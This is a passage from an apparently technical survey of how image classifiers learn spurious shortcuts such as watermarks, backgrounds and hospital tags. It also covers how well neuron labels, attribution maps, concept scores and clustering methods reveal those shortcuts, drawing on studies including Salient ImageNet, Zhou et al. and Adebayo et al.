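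In another experiment, Le and colleagues looked for patch-specific connections in the earlier layers. They froze the network's weights and learned which connections to keep, using training data that excluded benign images with patches. The pruned network performed almost equally well with and without a patch, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so the removed connections had also helped it recognise malignant lesions.

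Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks on clean and skewed versions of the same data and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. This study also found that the problem extends beyond the last layer, with contributions spread throughout the network. Shallow layers mostly encoded the cue, while deeper layers mostly lost core features, and switching off cue neurons in the last layer cannot restore a core feature that an earlier layer has lost.

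### Why transformers separate less cleanly

The average score for ViT-B/16 was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 for the ResNet18. Le and colleagues found no clear set of neurons that tracked only the cue. They suggest attention is responsible. By the last layer, a single neuron may depend on the lesion and the patch together, and its map spreads over both.

An ISIC photograph illustrates this. A transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In one later layer, four of the twelve heads gave the coloured patch a high weight when they updated a token from the lesion. Information about the patch could enter the lesion's token this way, though attention weights alone don't show how much it changed the token.

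The low scores do not mean that the transformer relied less on the cue, since its worst-group accuracy on ISIC was 16%, less than half the ResNet18's. Spread-out maps alone cannot explain the scores either, because a map spread evenly over a Waterbirds image would score about the background's share of the image, which is usually far more than 0.14. Grad-CAM may be part of the explanation, because its maps can point to the wrong place in a vision transformer. Transformers may therefore have cue neurons that this score misses.

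Refitting the readout gives clearer evidence about what the representation contains. It raised the transformer's worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76% on ISIC and from 66% to 86% on Waterbirds, while the average scores barely changed. The core feature was available in the final representation, but as a combination of neurons.

### Searching ImageNet for unknown cues

Computing the s-score requires a mask, so someone must already suspect the cue. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each, and nobody had a list of its shortcuts. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) therefore asked people to interpret neurons and decide which neurons responded to something other than the labelled object.

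They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to fool it. The neurons of such networks tend to be easier to interpret. The final representation has 2,048 neurons, far too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked the neurons by

importance of neuron j for class i = (mean activation of j on images predicted as i) × (readout weight from j to i),

and kept the top five. For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the images altered to increase its activation. Five workers judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose one of the last two, the neuron counted as spurious for that class.

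The first search covered five neurons for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 class-neuron pairs. Workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five neurons spurious.

Singla and Feizi then tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 depended on the regions marked by the neurons' heatmaps, using the heatmaps as masks to add noise there. Without noise, the network recognised 95.4% of the selected pictures of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6. These results concern the network's output, and they come from a different network from the one whose neurons the workers had labelled. The gap seen for drakes also did not hold on average across classes, where four standard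 networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones.

Later that year, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs it covered, 630 were spurious, and these were spread across 357 classes. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, was core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". A neuron is therefore spurious only relative to a particular class, and deleting this one to protect one class could harm another.

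Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the spurious neurons to sort each class's images by how strongly the cues appeared. All 89 networks they tested were less accurate on images with weak cues. The gap for each class was similar in size across networks, which suggests that the shortcuts come more from the training data than from the training method. They also fitted a new readout for Waterbirds on the frozen neurons of an ImageNet network, and found neurons that responded only to the background. Those neurons formed before any training on Waterbirds, so a background neuron is not necessarily a product of that dataset's shortcut.

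### Cues that trigger the class on their own

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) use a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger the class when the class object is absent. For example, a bird feeder would be harmful if it made the network answer "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present, but not if it only made the network more confident about a visible one.

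They also searched directions instead of single neurons. For class k, they multiply each neuron's activation by its readout weight, giving a vector ψ_k(x) whose entries add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis of these vectors over the class's training images yields directions v_l. The contribution of direction l to the class score is

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (projection of ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k on v_l),

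where ψ̄_k is the class average. The contributions of all directions add up to the class score, again apart from a constant. As with the invented units u1 and u2, a direction can isolate a cue that individual neurons mix with something else. Directions at right angles to each other are also less likely to pick out the same group of images several times.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 directions with the most variance. For each direction, they generated a picture that increased its contribution, starting from a plain grey image. They kept the ten directions whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher marked a direction as spurious if its picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images where the direction was strongest all contained that same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object.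 Labelling all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. 322 features in 230 classes remained after a second person checked the results.

To confirm that the cues alone could produce the predictions, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for pictures that contained a cue but not the object. Four networks classified pictures of graffiti as freight cars and pictures of plants as koalas. They also classified some photographs of bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Neuhaus and colleagues selected 100 cues, collected 75 such photographs for each, and published them as Spurious ImageNet.

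Each network's score is the probability that it assigns a higher class probability to a random real example of the class than to a random photograph of the cue alone, so a network that ignores the cue should score close to 1. The adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 0.630. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet scored 0.850, and a version first trained on a larger set of 21,000 classes scored 0.917. A photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it, so these scores describe difficult cases and don't estimate how often networks label an ordinary picture of a bird feeder as a hummingbird.

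When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class scores, the ResNet50 improved from 0.630 to 0.763, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The directions therefore affected the output and carried little else that the network needed. But much of the confusion remained, so other directions probably carried some of the cue.

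The two searches disagree on some classes. The five neurons that Singla and Feizi examined for "hummingbird" responded to similar images, and none revealed the bird feeder. Their total is larger, 630 against 322, because they used a looser criterion and a different network.

More recent work has tried to replace the human labellers. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to describe neurons and uses the Salient ImageNet labels for comparison. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one image token at a time, instead of analysing neurons, to find images where the model's answer depends on something outside the object.

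Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders, which approximate part of a transformer's computation with sparse features and learn how features in one layer feed those in later layers. The researchers then flagged features that connect strongly to a class but rarely appear with it in a mixed collection of images. This method found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds without human labels. However, it would mistake a cue that accompanies nearly every example of a class for a core feature.

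Chen and colleagues also tested features on Waterbirds with a classifier built on CLIP. They found the features that mattered on water backgrounds and those that mattered on land, then replaced every feature not in both sets with its average value. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing random features instead lowered the first to 22% and raised the second to 100%. They report only these two groups, and in both experiments the accuracies moved in opposite directions, so part of the improvement could come from a general shift towards the answer "waterbird". Results for landbirds on water would help show whether it does.

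### Overlap with a mask and what caused the activation

Most of these searches use a heatmap, and a heatmap that overlaps the cue is only indirect evidence that the cue caused the activation. Le and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to respond to the edge of the coloured patch. Its heatmap lay mostly just outside the patch's mask, so its s-score was too low and it was classed as unrelated to the patch. The opposite error is possible in a transformer, where a unit can activate at background positions because of the bird.

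*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) compared heatmaps with a more direct test. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes, with masks for the objects and for 18 attributes such as wheels and floppy ears. They added noise to the object or to the background and recorded how much accuracy each network lost. Adversarially trained ResNets were much more sensitive to the background, relative to the object, than ordinary ones. But Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects by a similar amount on average across networks, so comparing the overlap alone would have missed a large difference in what the networks relied on. These maps were for class predictions, but the s-score uses the same method for neurons.

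*DiG-IN* (2023) checked eight neurons from the Salient ImageNet search by generating new images that change a neuron's activation while trying to preserve the object. The heatmaps for the four spurious neurons fell mostly outside the object, while those for the four core neurons fell more on it. This supports the workers' labels, but the final measurement was again the share of a heatmap outside a mask. Trying to preserve the object also pushes the changes into the background, which raises that share even for core neurons.

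### What the strongest images leave out

A label based on the top five images may not describe what the neuron does on the rest. Singla and Feizi tested this for 160 spurious neurons. For each neuron, they took the 65 images of a class that activated it most, and asked workers whether the heatmaps for the five images with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest showed the same thing. Most workers said they did for 152 of the neurons. Singla and colleagues widened the test to the top 260 images, about a fifth of each class. The labels held for 96.5% of core pairs but only 86.8% of spurious ones.

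Moayeri and colleagues ran a stricter test with RIVAL10, because its masks name the attribute. For each neuron, they made Grad-CAM maps on the ten training images of a class that activated it most, and measured the overlap with an attribute's mask as

overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region).

They chose the neuron with the highest average overlap for each attribute and repeated the measurement on new images. For floppy ears on dogs, the chosen neuron's overlap averaged 0.50, the value for two regions of equal size that share two thirds of their pixels, so the label carried over to new dogs reasonably well. But all the test images showed dogs with floppy ears, so the test could not show whether the neuron also responds to other things.

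In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object to judging labels by the top images because this does not check weaker activations, or whether every image that fits the label activates the neuron. They recommend measuring the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept over all images. In their comparison, the best descriptions of vision neurons were weighted sums of concepts, such as dog and cat weighted three to two, which suggests that a single label often leaves something out.

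Even a correlation over all images can't show which feature a unit tracks unless enough of the images are exceptions to the shortcut. Take the invented unit h1 = b + 4s, where b is the bird type and s is the background. On training data where 95% of birds match their background, the unit's correlation is 0.996 with water and 0.94 with waterbirds, so both labels seem to fit very well. On a balanced set, where half the birds match their background, the correlations are 0.97 and 0.24, and only "water" still fits.

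Inputs that score in the middle of a unit's range can reveal a shortcut that the highest-scoring inputs don't. For h1, the mismatched birds lie at 1 and 4, between the two matched groups. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) demonstrated this with a network that learned to name simple white shapes. In about 60% of the training images, the position matched the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of the position bias. Six images with scores near zero included three of other shapes on the left, as well as squares that were not on the left.

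They turned this into a method for finding exceptions without cue labels. For each class, they collected images with scores near zero, removed likely labelling errors, grouped the rest by their representations and looked through the groups for a pattern. They then refitted the readout on a balanced selection. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds, and from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender.

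O'Mahony and colleagues studied only output neurons and left hidden layers to later work. The network is uncertain about images with an output score near zero, and these are likely to include the ones where the cue and the core feature disagree. A hidden neuron has no such boundary, so researchers would have to sample its whole range. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts a neuron mixes, still starts from the strongest activations, but notes that collecting more of them covers a wider range and may capture more of the neuron's concepts.

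## When researchers plant a shortcut, do explanations reveal it?

Attribution maps are hard to check on ordinary photographs because nobody knows in advance which pixels the network used. To make checking easier, researchers can plant a shortcut by adding a cue to the training images of one class, then train a network on them and see whether an explanation points to the cue. Nearly all of these experiments test explanations of a class score, not of an internal unit's activation, so their results apply to units only indirectly.

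Researchers who plant a cue still can't be sure what a correct explanation should highlight, because the network may not use the cue. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and assumed that a correct attribution map would highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on those images was accurate whether it saw only the background, only the animal or both. A map that highlighted the dog could therefore have been correct. Cutting the dog out of the picture does not isolate the background, because the hole still has a dog's outline.

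### Making the cue indispensable

Zhou and colleagues solve this by changing the labels as well as the images. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. The expected accuracy of a network that uses only the original content is then at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5, nothing in the original images predicts the labels. They then add a cue that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image. A network that labels 95% of 200 new images correctly must be using the watermark, because the chance of doing so by guessing is far below one in a trillion.

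The network can also use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could look only at the top edge and answer "negative" whenever it is empty. For a negative image, the correct map would then highlight the empty top edge and not the watermark at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the correct region as every pixel that any version of the cue could have changed, which they call the joint effective region. They score a map by the share of its total attribution that falls there:

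Attr% = (sum of |s_i| over pixels in the region) / (sum of |s_i| over all pixels),

where s_i is the score of pixel i. At r = 0.5, a correct map of a near-perfect network should score close to 100%. A random map scores, on average, the region's share of the image.

### How much attribution falls on the cue

The photographs covered pairs of similar bird species, with 1,000 training images per species. Zhou and colleagues planted one of five cues: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch with r = 0.5, and 70% of them exceeded 95% test accuracy.

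None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to 100% on these networks. The methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME (which hides segments of the image and fits a linear model to the responses) and a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. That is only about halfway between the scores of a random map and a perfect one, and the result depended strongly on the type of cue.

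The maps often highlighted the watermark's location better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" by default if there is none. Methods like LIME can hide a watermark but cannot add a missing one. The map for a negative answer may therefore highlight the bird without showing the user that the answer depended on the absence of a watermark in the corner.

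The scores also mostly failed to track the network's growing reliance on the cue during training. At r = 0.5, test accuracy can rise only if the network uses the cue more, so the attribution share should rise too. It clearly rose for SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was slight or noisy for the other combinations. Making the cue more visible, for example by enlarging the watermark's text from 7 to 15 pixels, consistently helped only SHAP on watermarks. No method reliably found cues that are hard to see, which are the ones researchers most need help with.

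In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds themselves became more and more predictive. They used Shapley values to set a standard, treating the cue and the original content as two contributors to the network's accuracy. For a perfect network, the cue's share should be at least

1.5 − r,

which falls from 100% at r = 0.5 to 50% at r = 1. SHAP followed the expected decline on watermarks but not on the other cues. This standard is weaker than the one at r = 0.5, because its definition asks whether the cue determines the label, not whether the network uses the cue. At r = 1, it would assign half the credit to the watermark even if the network ignored it and recognised every bird. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this consequence is counter-intuitive.

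They recommend that developers test their chosen explanation method before using it on a real network, by training a network that has to use a known cue and checking that the method highlights that cue.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

A user who does not know the cue may also have no picture that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, designed their tests for this situation. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. In each task, they added one of three cues to the images in a single class: an "MGH" hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

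Zhou and colleagues use the labels to guarantee reliance, whereas Adebayo and colleagues measure it after training. Their spurious score is

P(network predicts class j with the cue added | it did not predict j without the cue),

where j is the class that had the cue in training. A score of 0.9 means that adding the tag changes 90% of the other answers to "pre-puberty". Since only the cue changes, this measures reliance directly. They counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

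They then compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made these comparisons:

- The known-cue measure compares a reliant network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
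- The unknown-cue measure compares the maps of a reliant and a normal network on images without the cue. A high value means that a user who has only such images gets no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a reliant and a normal network on images with the cue. A high value means that a normal network could be mistaken for a reliant one. A variant compares the normal network's map directly with the ideal map.

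The results for hand X-rays include guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back to the image.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
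| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also, to a lesser degree, when the network did not. In the dog-breed task the two cases were almost indistinguishable, with plain gradient maps scoring 0.76 against the ideal map for normal networks and 0.71 for reliant ones. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence of reliance in that task, and the dispute over highlighted watermarks is about false alarms of this kind. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the known tag but also gave the most false alarms, as expected of a method that highlights any conspicuous mark.

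The unknown-cue figures are harder to interpret. They are low for three of the methods, so the maps of reliant and normal networks differ even on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps give no usable warning, because nothing in them points to a tag when the image doesn't contain one. The figures would be easier to interpret if they were compared with the similarity between two normal networks, whose maps may differ just as much.

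The ideal map is also a demanding standard, because a high spurious score shows that the tag can override the hand, but not that the network doesn't use the hand when both are present. Some of the attribution outside the tag could therefore be correct. Zhou and colleagues' coin-toss labels avoid this problem.

All four methods did badly on blur, with known-cue scores between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. On blurred images, the maps of reliant networks were more similar to those of normal networks than to the ideal map. It is unclear how badly the methods failed, because an appendix table that appears to report the same measure gives much higher values for blur on hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92. A more basic difficulty is that even if a map highlights the whole background, the user still has to notice that the background is blurred and that the blur, not something in the background,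 is the cause.

### Explanations by concept and by training image

Adebayo and colleagues also evaluated TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an explanation method that uses the network's internal representations. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the representations of images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, from those of other images. The classifier gives a direction for the concept, and TCAV measures how sensitive the class score is to a small step in that direction.

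When the researchers tested for each cue by name, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the scores of reliant and normal networks did not differ significantly, so the scores would not have alerted a user to the shortcut. An automated method that cuts images into segments and treats each kind of segment as a possible concept does not need a named cue. But in their test, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

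They also ranked training images by their estimated influence on the network's answer. If the test image had a tag and the network relied on it, tagged training images moved up the ranking. A user would see this change only after choosing a tagged test image. One common quality measure, the share of top-ranked training images from the test image's class, improved when the network relied on the cue, so a faulty network could look more trustworthy than a normal one.

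### What 200 participants concluded

To test whether explanations help people, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the classifier's predictions. These are the median ratings:

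| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Reliant network, uninformed | Reliant network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the reliant network. Explanations were of some use to uninformed participants, who rated the reliant network 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. But a 3 means undecided, and participants who saw influential training images also gave normal networks a 3. Single-point differences also warrant some caution, because informed participants who saw only predictions rated the reliant network higher than the normal one for no obvious reason.

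These results don't contradict the more encouraging user study of concept relevance propagation, because participants in that study had to judge one named cue, a black border.

### Information that people miss

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown cue even if people can't see it. They replaced the human user with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network being explained relies on a shortcut. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks not used to train it, where 50% is no better than guessing.

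The score comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of reliant networks and those of normal ones. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were not good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead. It has the advantage of allowing direct comparisons between heatmaps, training images and concept scores, which Adebayo and colleagues had measured in different units.

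The images came from dSprites, a collection of plain two-dimensional shapes, and 3dshapes, a collection of simple rendered objects. The cues were a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Heatmaps came from integrated gradients, and concept scores came from a method that predicts concepts from the network's activations.

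| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, dSprites | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Influential training images, dSprites | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Concept scores, dSprites | 72% | 71% | 74% |
| Heatmaps, 3dshapes | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Influential training images, 3dshapes | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| Concept scores, 3dshapes | 60% | 72% | 57% |

These averages include images that contain the cue. The harder test uses images without the cue, from a different class than the one with the shortcut. On these images, heatmaps still identified networks that relied on the shortcut with 59% to 69% accuracy on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes. The 3dshapes heatmaps did not look suspicious to a human observer.

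Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity measures. In a toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps, while the team's own classifier was 51% accurate on the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found very low similarity between random images, so the index seems to depend heavily on the kind of map. Its values should not be compared across experiments.

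In their reply, Cardozo and colleagues rebut the claim that explanations contain no information about an unseen cue, but not the finding that people fail to use them. They agree that the evidence is often invisible to users. Their classifier has the same limitation as a probe of a network's internal state, because it shows that the information is present but not that anyone would find it by looking.

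The classifier also learned from labeled examples that a real user would not have. It was trained on 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted into reliant and normal, and the reliant ones all used the same cue it was later tested on. Someone who could assemble such a collection would already know the cue. Training the classifier on squares and testing it on stripes would better match the task of detecting an unknown shortcut. Even a correct classification would show only that some shortcut exists, without identifying it.

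It is also unclear how well the figures apply to photographs. The synthetic images vary in little besides the shape and a few of its properties, so a slight but consistent difference between heatmaps is easier to learn. Even moving from one synthetic dataset to the other raised the score for heatmaps from about 80% to nearly 100% and lowered the score for influential training images from 89% to 68% for the square. The near-perfect scores may also reflect some general effect of training on altered images rather than the cue's location.

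### Grouping heatmaps to find unnamed cues

A single heatmap with a highlighted corner is easy to dismiss, but a hundred of them in one class are not. Spectral relevance analysis looks for such groups automatically. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced the method, which has these steps:

1. Make a map for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
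2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the ones most similar to it and divide the resulting graph into clusters.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph to judge how many clusters there are.

If the maps form k completely separate groups, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. If the groups are almost separate, k eigenvalues are small and the next one is clearly larger. A researcher then looks at the images in each cluster and decides whether their shared pattern is legitimate.

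Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this method to an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, using horse pictures from the PASCAL VOC collection. They found four clusters of maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted a photographer's tag that appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The tag formed two clusters because its position differs between portrait and landscape pictures. This suggests that the method groups maps by where they are bright, so it may miss a cue whose position varies from image to image.

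Nobody had planted the tag, so the researchers confirmed its effect by editing pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" answer, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers also used the analysis on a neural network trained on the same task, and found a cue that people had missed when inspecting heatmaps from all 20 classes. Pictures were padded to make them square, and the padding was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by this padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

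Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested the method on planted cues. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, and for each network coloured 20% of the training examples of one digit. To see whether a network had learned the shortcut, they coloured every test digit and measured how far accuracy fell below its usual 98–99%. They also gave each class a separability score, which is high when the clusters of heatmaps are far apart relative to the spread within them.

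The maps for coloured and white digits separated clearly in the networks for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. In all of these except the network for 1, accuracy on coloured digits dropped below 30%, so the clusters revealed shortcuts with a large effect. The network for 2 had hardly learned the colour, and its maps did not separate. But the network for 8 often misclassified coloured digits as 8s and still had a separability score near zero. The network for 1 had a high score, although colour caused it comparatively few errors. The method therefore found most of the learned shortcuts, but it could miss one, and its score did not measure a shortcut's strength.

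Anders and colleagues then ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by this score. They inspected the classes and found that high scores were a good guide to likely shortcuts, including mannequin heads in pictures of stoles and a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks. Some classes with very low scores also contained shortcuts. The researchers had not planted any of these shortcuts, so their judgements rest on what they considered part of each class.

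The analysis depends on differences between maps within a class. If only some horse pictures have a tag, their maps form a separate cluster. If every horse picture had one, the maps could all highlight it, and no separate cluster would form. The analysis could therefore miss a shortcut that matches its label perfectly, like the backgrounds in some versions of Waterbirds.

Anders and colleagues also grouped maps of how the class score depends on intermediate layers. For laptops and mountain bikes, the clusters separated best at the pixel level, where the suspicious ones showed one repeated laptop design and a grey border with a watermark. For swimming trunks, the clusters separated best at an intermediate layer. The two most distinct clusters there contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third revealed a likely shortcut, men's bare upper bodies. More complex cues seem to separate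 best in deeper layers, although a person still has to recognise which clusters matter.

### Tracing an absent cue to the training images

When a missing cue causes an error, a heatmap of the test image cannot highlight that cue. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, showed this by adding a red square to training pictures of sheep but not to pictures of cows. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square, so it often labelled sheep without one as cows. In one such picture, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing square was the problem.

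Their method looks for the cause in the training images instead. It first measures how similarly a training image and the test image would change the network's weights:

S = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image)),

where L is the network's loss on an image and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights. If S is positive, a small training step on the first image should also reduce the loss on the second. If S is negative, the step should increase it. The method then takes the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image. The resulting map shows which parts of that image S is most sensitive to. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

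Bacha and George checked the maps by training on parts of images. With photographs from CIFAR-10, they kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in an influential image, took one training step on it and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage remained statistically clear when they kept up to 60% of the pixels. This is evidence that the highlighted pixels affect learning, although the check used one extra step at the end of training rather than the full course.

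They also varied the strength of a planted shortcut. They trained networks to distinguish dogs, ships and automobiles, and added a coloured patch to the lower right corner of some dog pictures. The share of dог pictures with a patch ranged from 0% to 100% over 17 levels, with a new network trained at each. As the share rose, accuracy fell on ships with the patch added and on dogs without one. It fell sooner on the ships, while the networks still recognised most dogs without a patch until nearly every training dog had one.

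At each level, Bacha and George took five ship images with the patch and found the ten training images that worked most strongly against the correct answer. They then measured how much of the top 10% of each map lay inside the patch. This share rose with the proportion of patched dogs, as expected if the maps track the network's reliance on the patch. But part of the rise could occur simply because a selected training image is more likely to contain a patch when more dogs have one. A useful comparison would be a network trained with the patch spread evenly over all three classes. If its maps also highlighted the patch, the method would have the same false-alarm problem that Adebayo and colleagues found in ordinary gradient maps.

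The method can help with an unknown cue, because a user can start from an error without knowing its cause. But in the ship experiment, the researchers chose test images that already contained the patch. The sheep example is closer to real use, but it is one demonstration with a bright square in a fixed place.

### What the class-score tests imply for units

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what an explanation of the network's output should show, but not necessarily what an explanation of each unit inside it should show. In the invented network with h1 = b + 4s and h2 = 2b, the original readout relies heavily on the background, but h2 doesn't depend on it, so a correct map for h2 gives the background no weight. Zhou and colleagues' test, applied unchanged to h2, would give that correct map a score of zero. To test a map of one unit, researchers need to know how much adding the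 cue changes that unit.

When a class score is a weighted sum of units and its gradient or integrated-gradients map gives a cue the wrong credit, the map of at least one unit must also be wrong. Adding the cue changes the class score by the weighted sum of the changes in the units, and the class-score map is the same weighted sum of the units' maps. If every unit's map credited the cue correctly, the class-score map would too.

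A correct class-score map is weaker evidence about the units, because errors in the units' maps can cancel. Suppose the readout is h1 − h2, and each unit's map gives the cue 2 points too much credit. The subtraction cancels the errors, and the class-score map is exactly right. This argument concerns signed credit, whereas Zhou and colleagues ignored the sign and Adebayo and colleagues compared how maps look, so their numbers can't be converted directly into error rates for units.

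Anders and colleagues also tried to find a planted cue using activations without attribution. They added a 3 × 3 pixel patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a small network. They found the direction in which the activations for aeroplanes varied most and flagged the pictures furthest from the average along it. This identified the patched pictures barely better than chance. When they instead put the patch on pictures from other classes and relabelled those as aeroplanes, the same procedure identified the patched pictures perfectly.

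The relabelled pictures stand out because they show cats or ships among aeroplanes, and only the patch connects them to their label. A picture with an ordinary shortcut shows a real aeroplane as well as the patch, so its activations can resemble those for any other aeroplane picture. The network may also have relied on the patch only weakly, since it could recognise aeroplanes without it. Even if the network encoded the patch clearly, the direction of greatest variation in its activations could reflect something else, such as the colour of the sky.

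## Does a highlighted watermark show that the model learned to use it?

In the best-known example of an attribution map exposing a shortcut, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found a photographer's tag on horse pictures. They edited the pictures and showed that the Fisher vector classifier's output depended on the tag. Researchers now dispute whether the map alone would have shown this.

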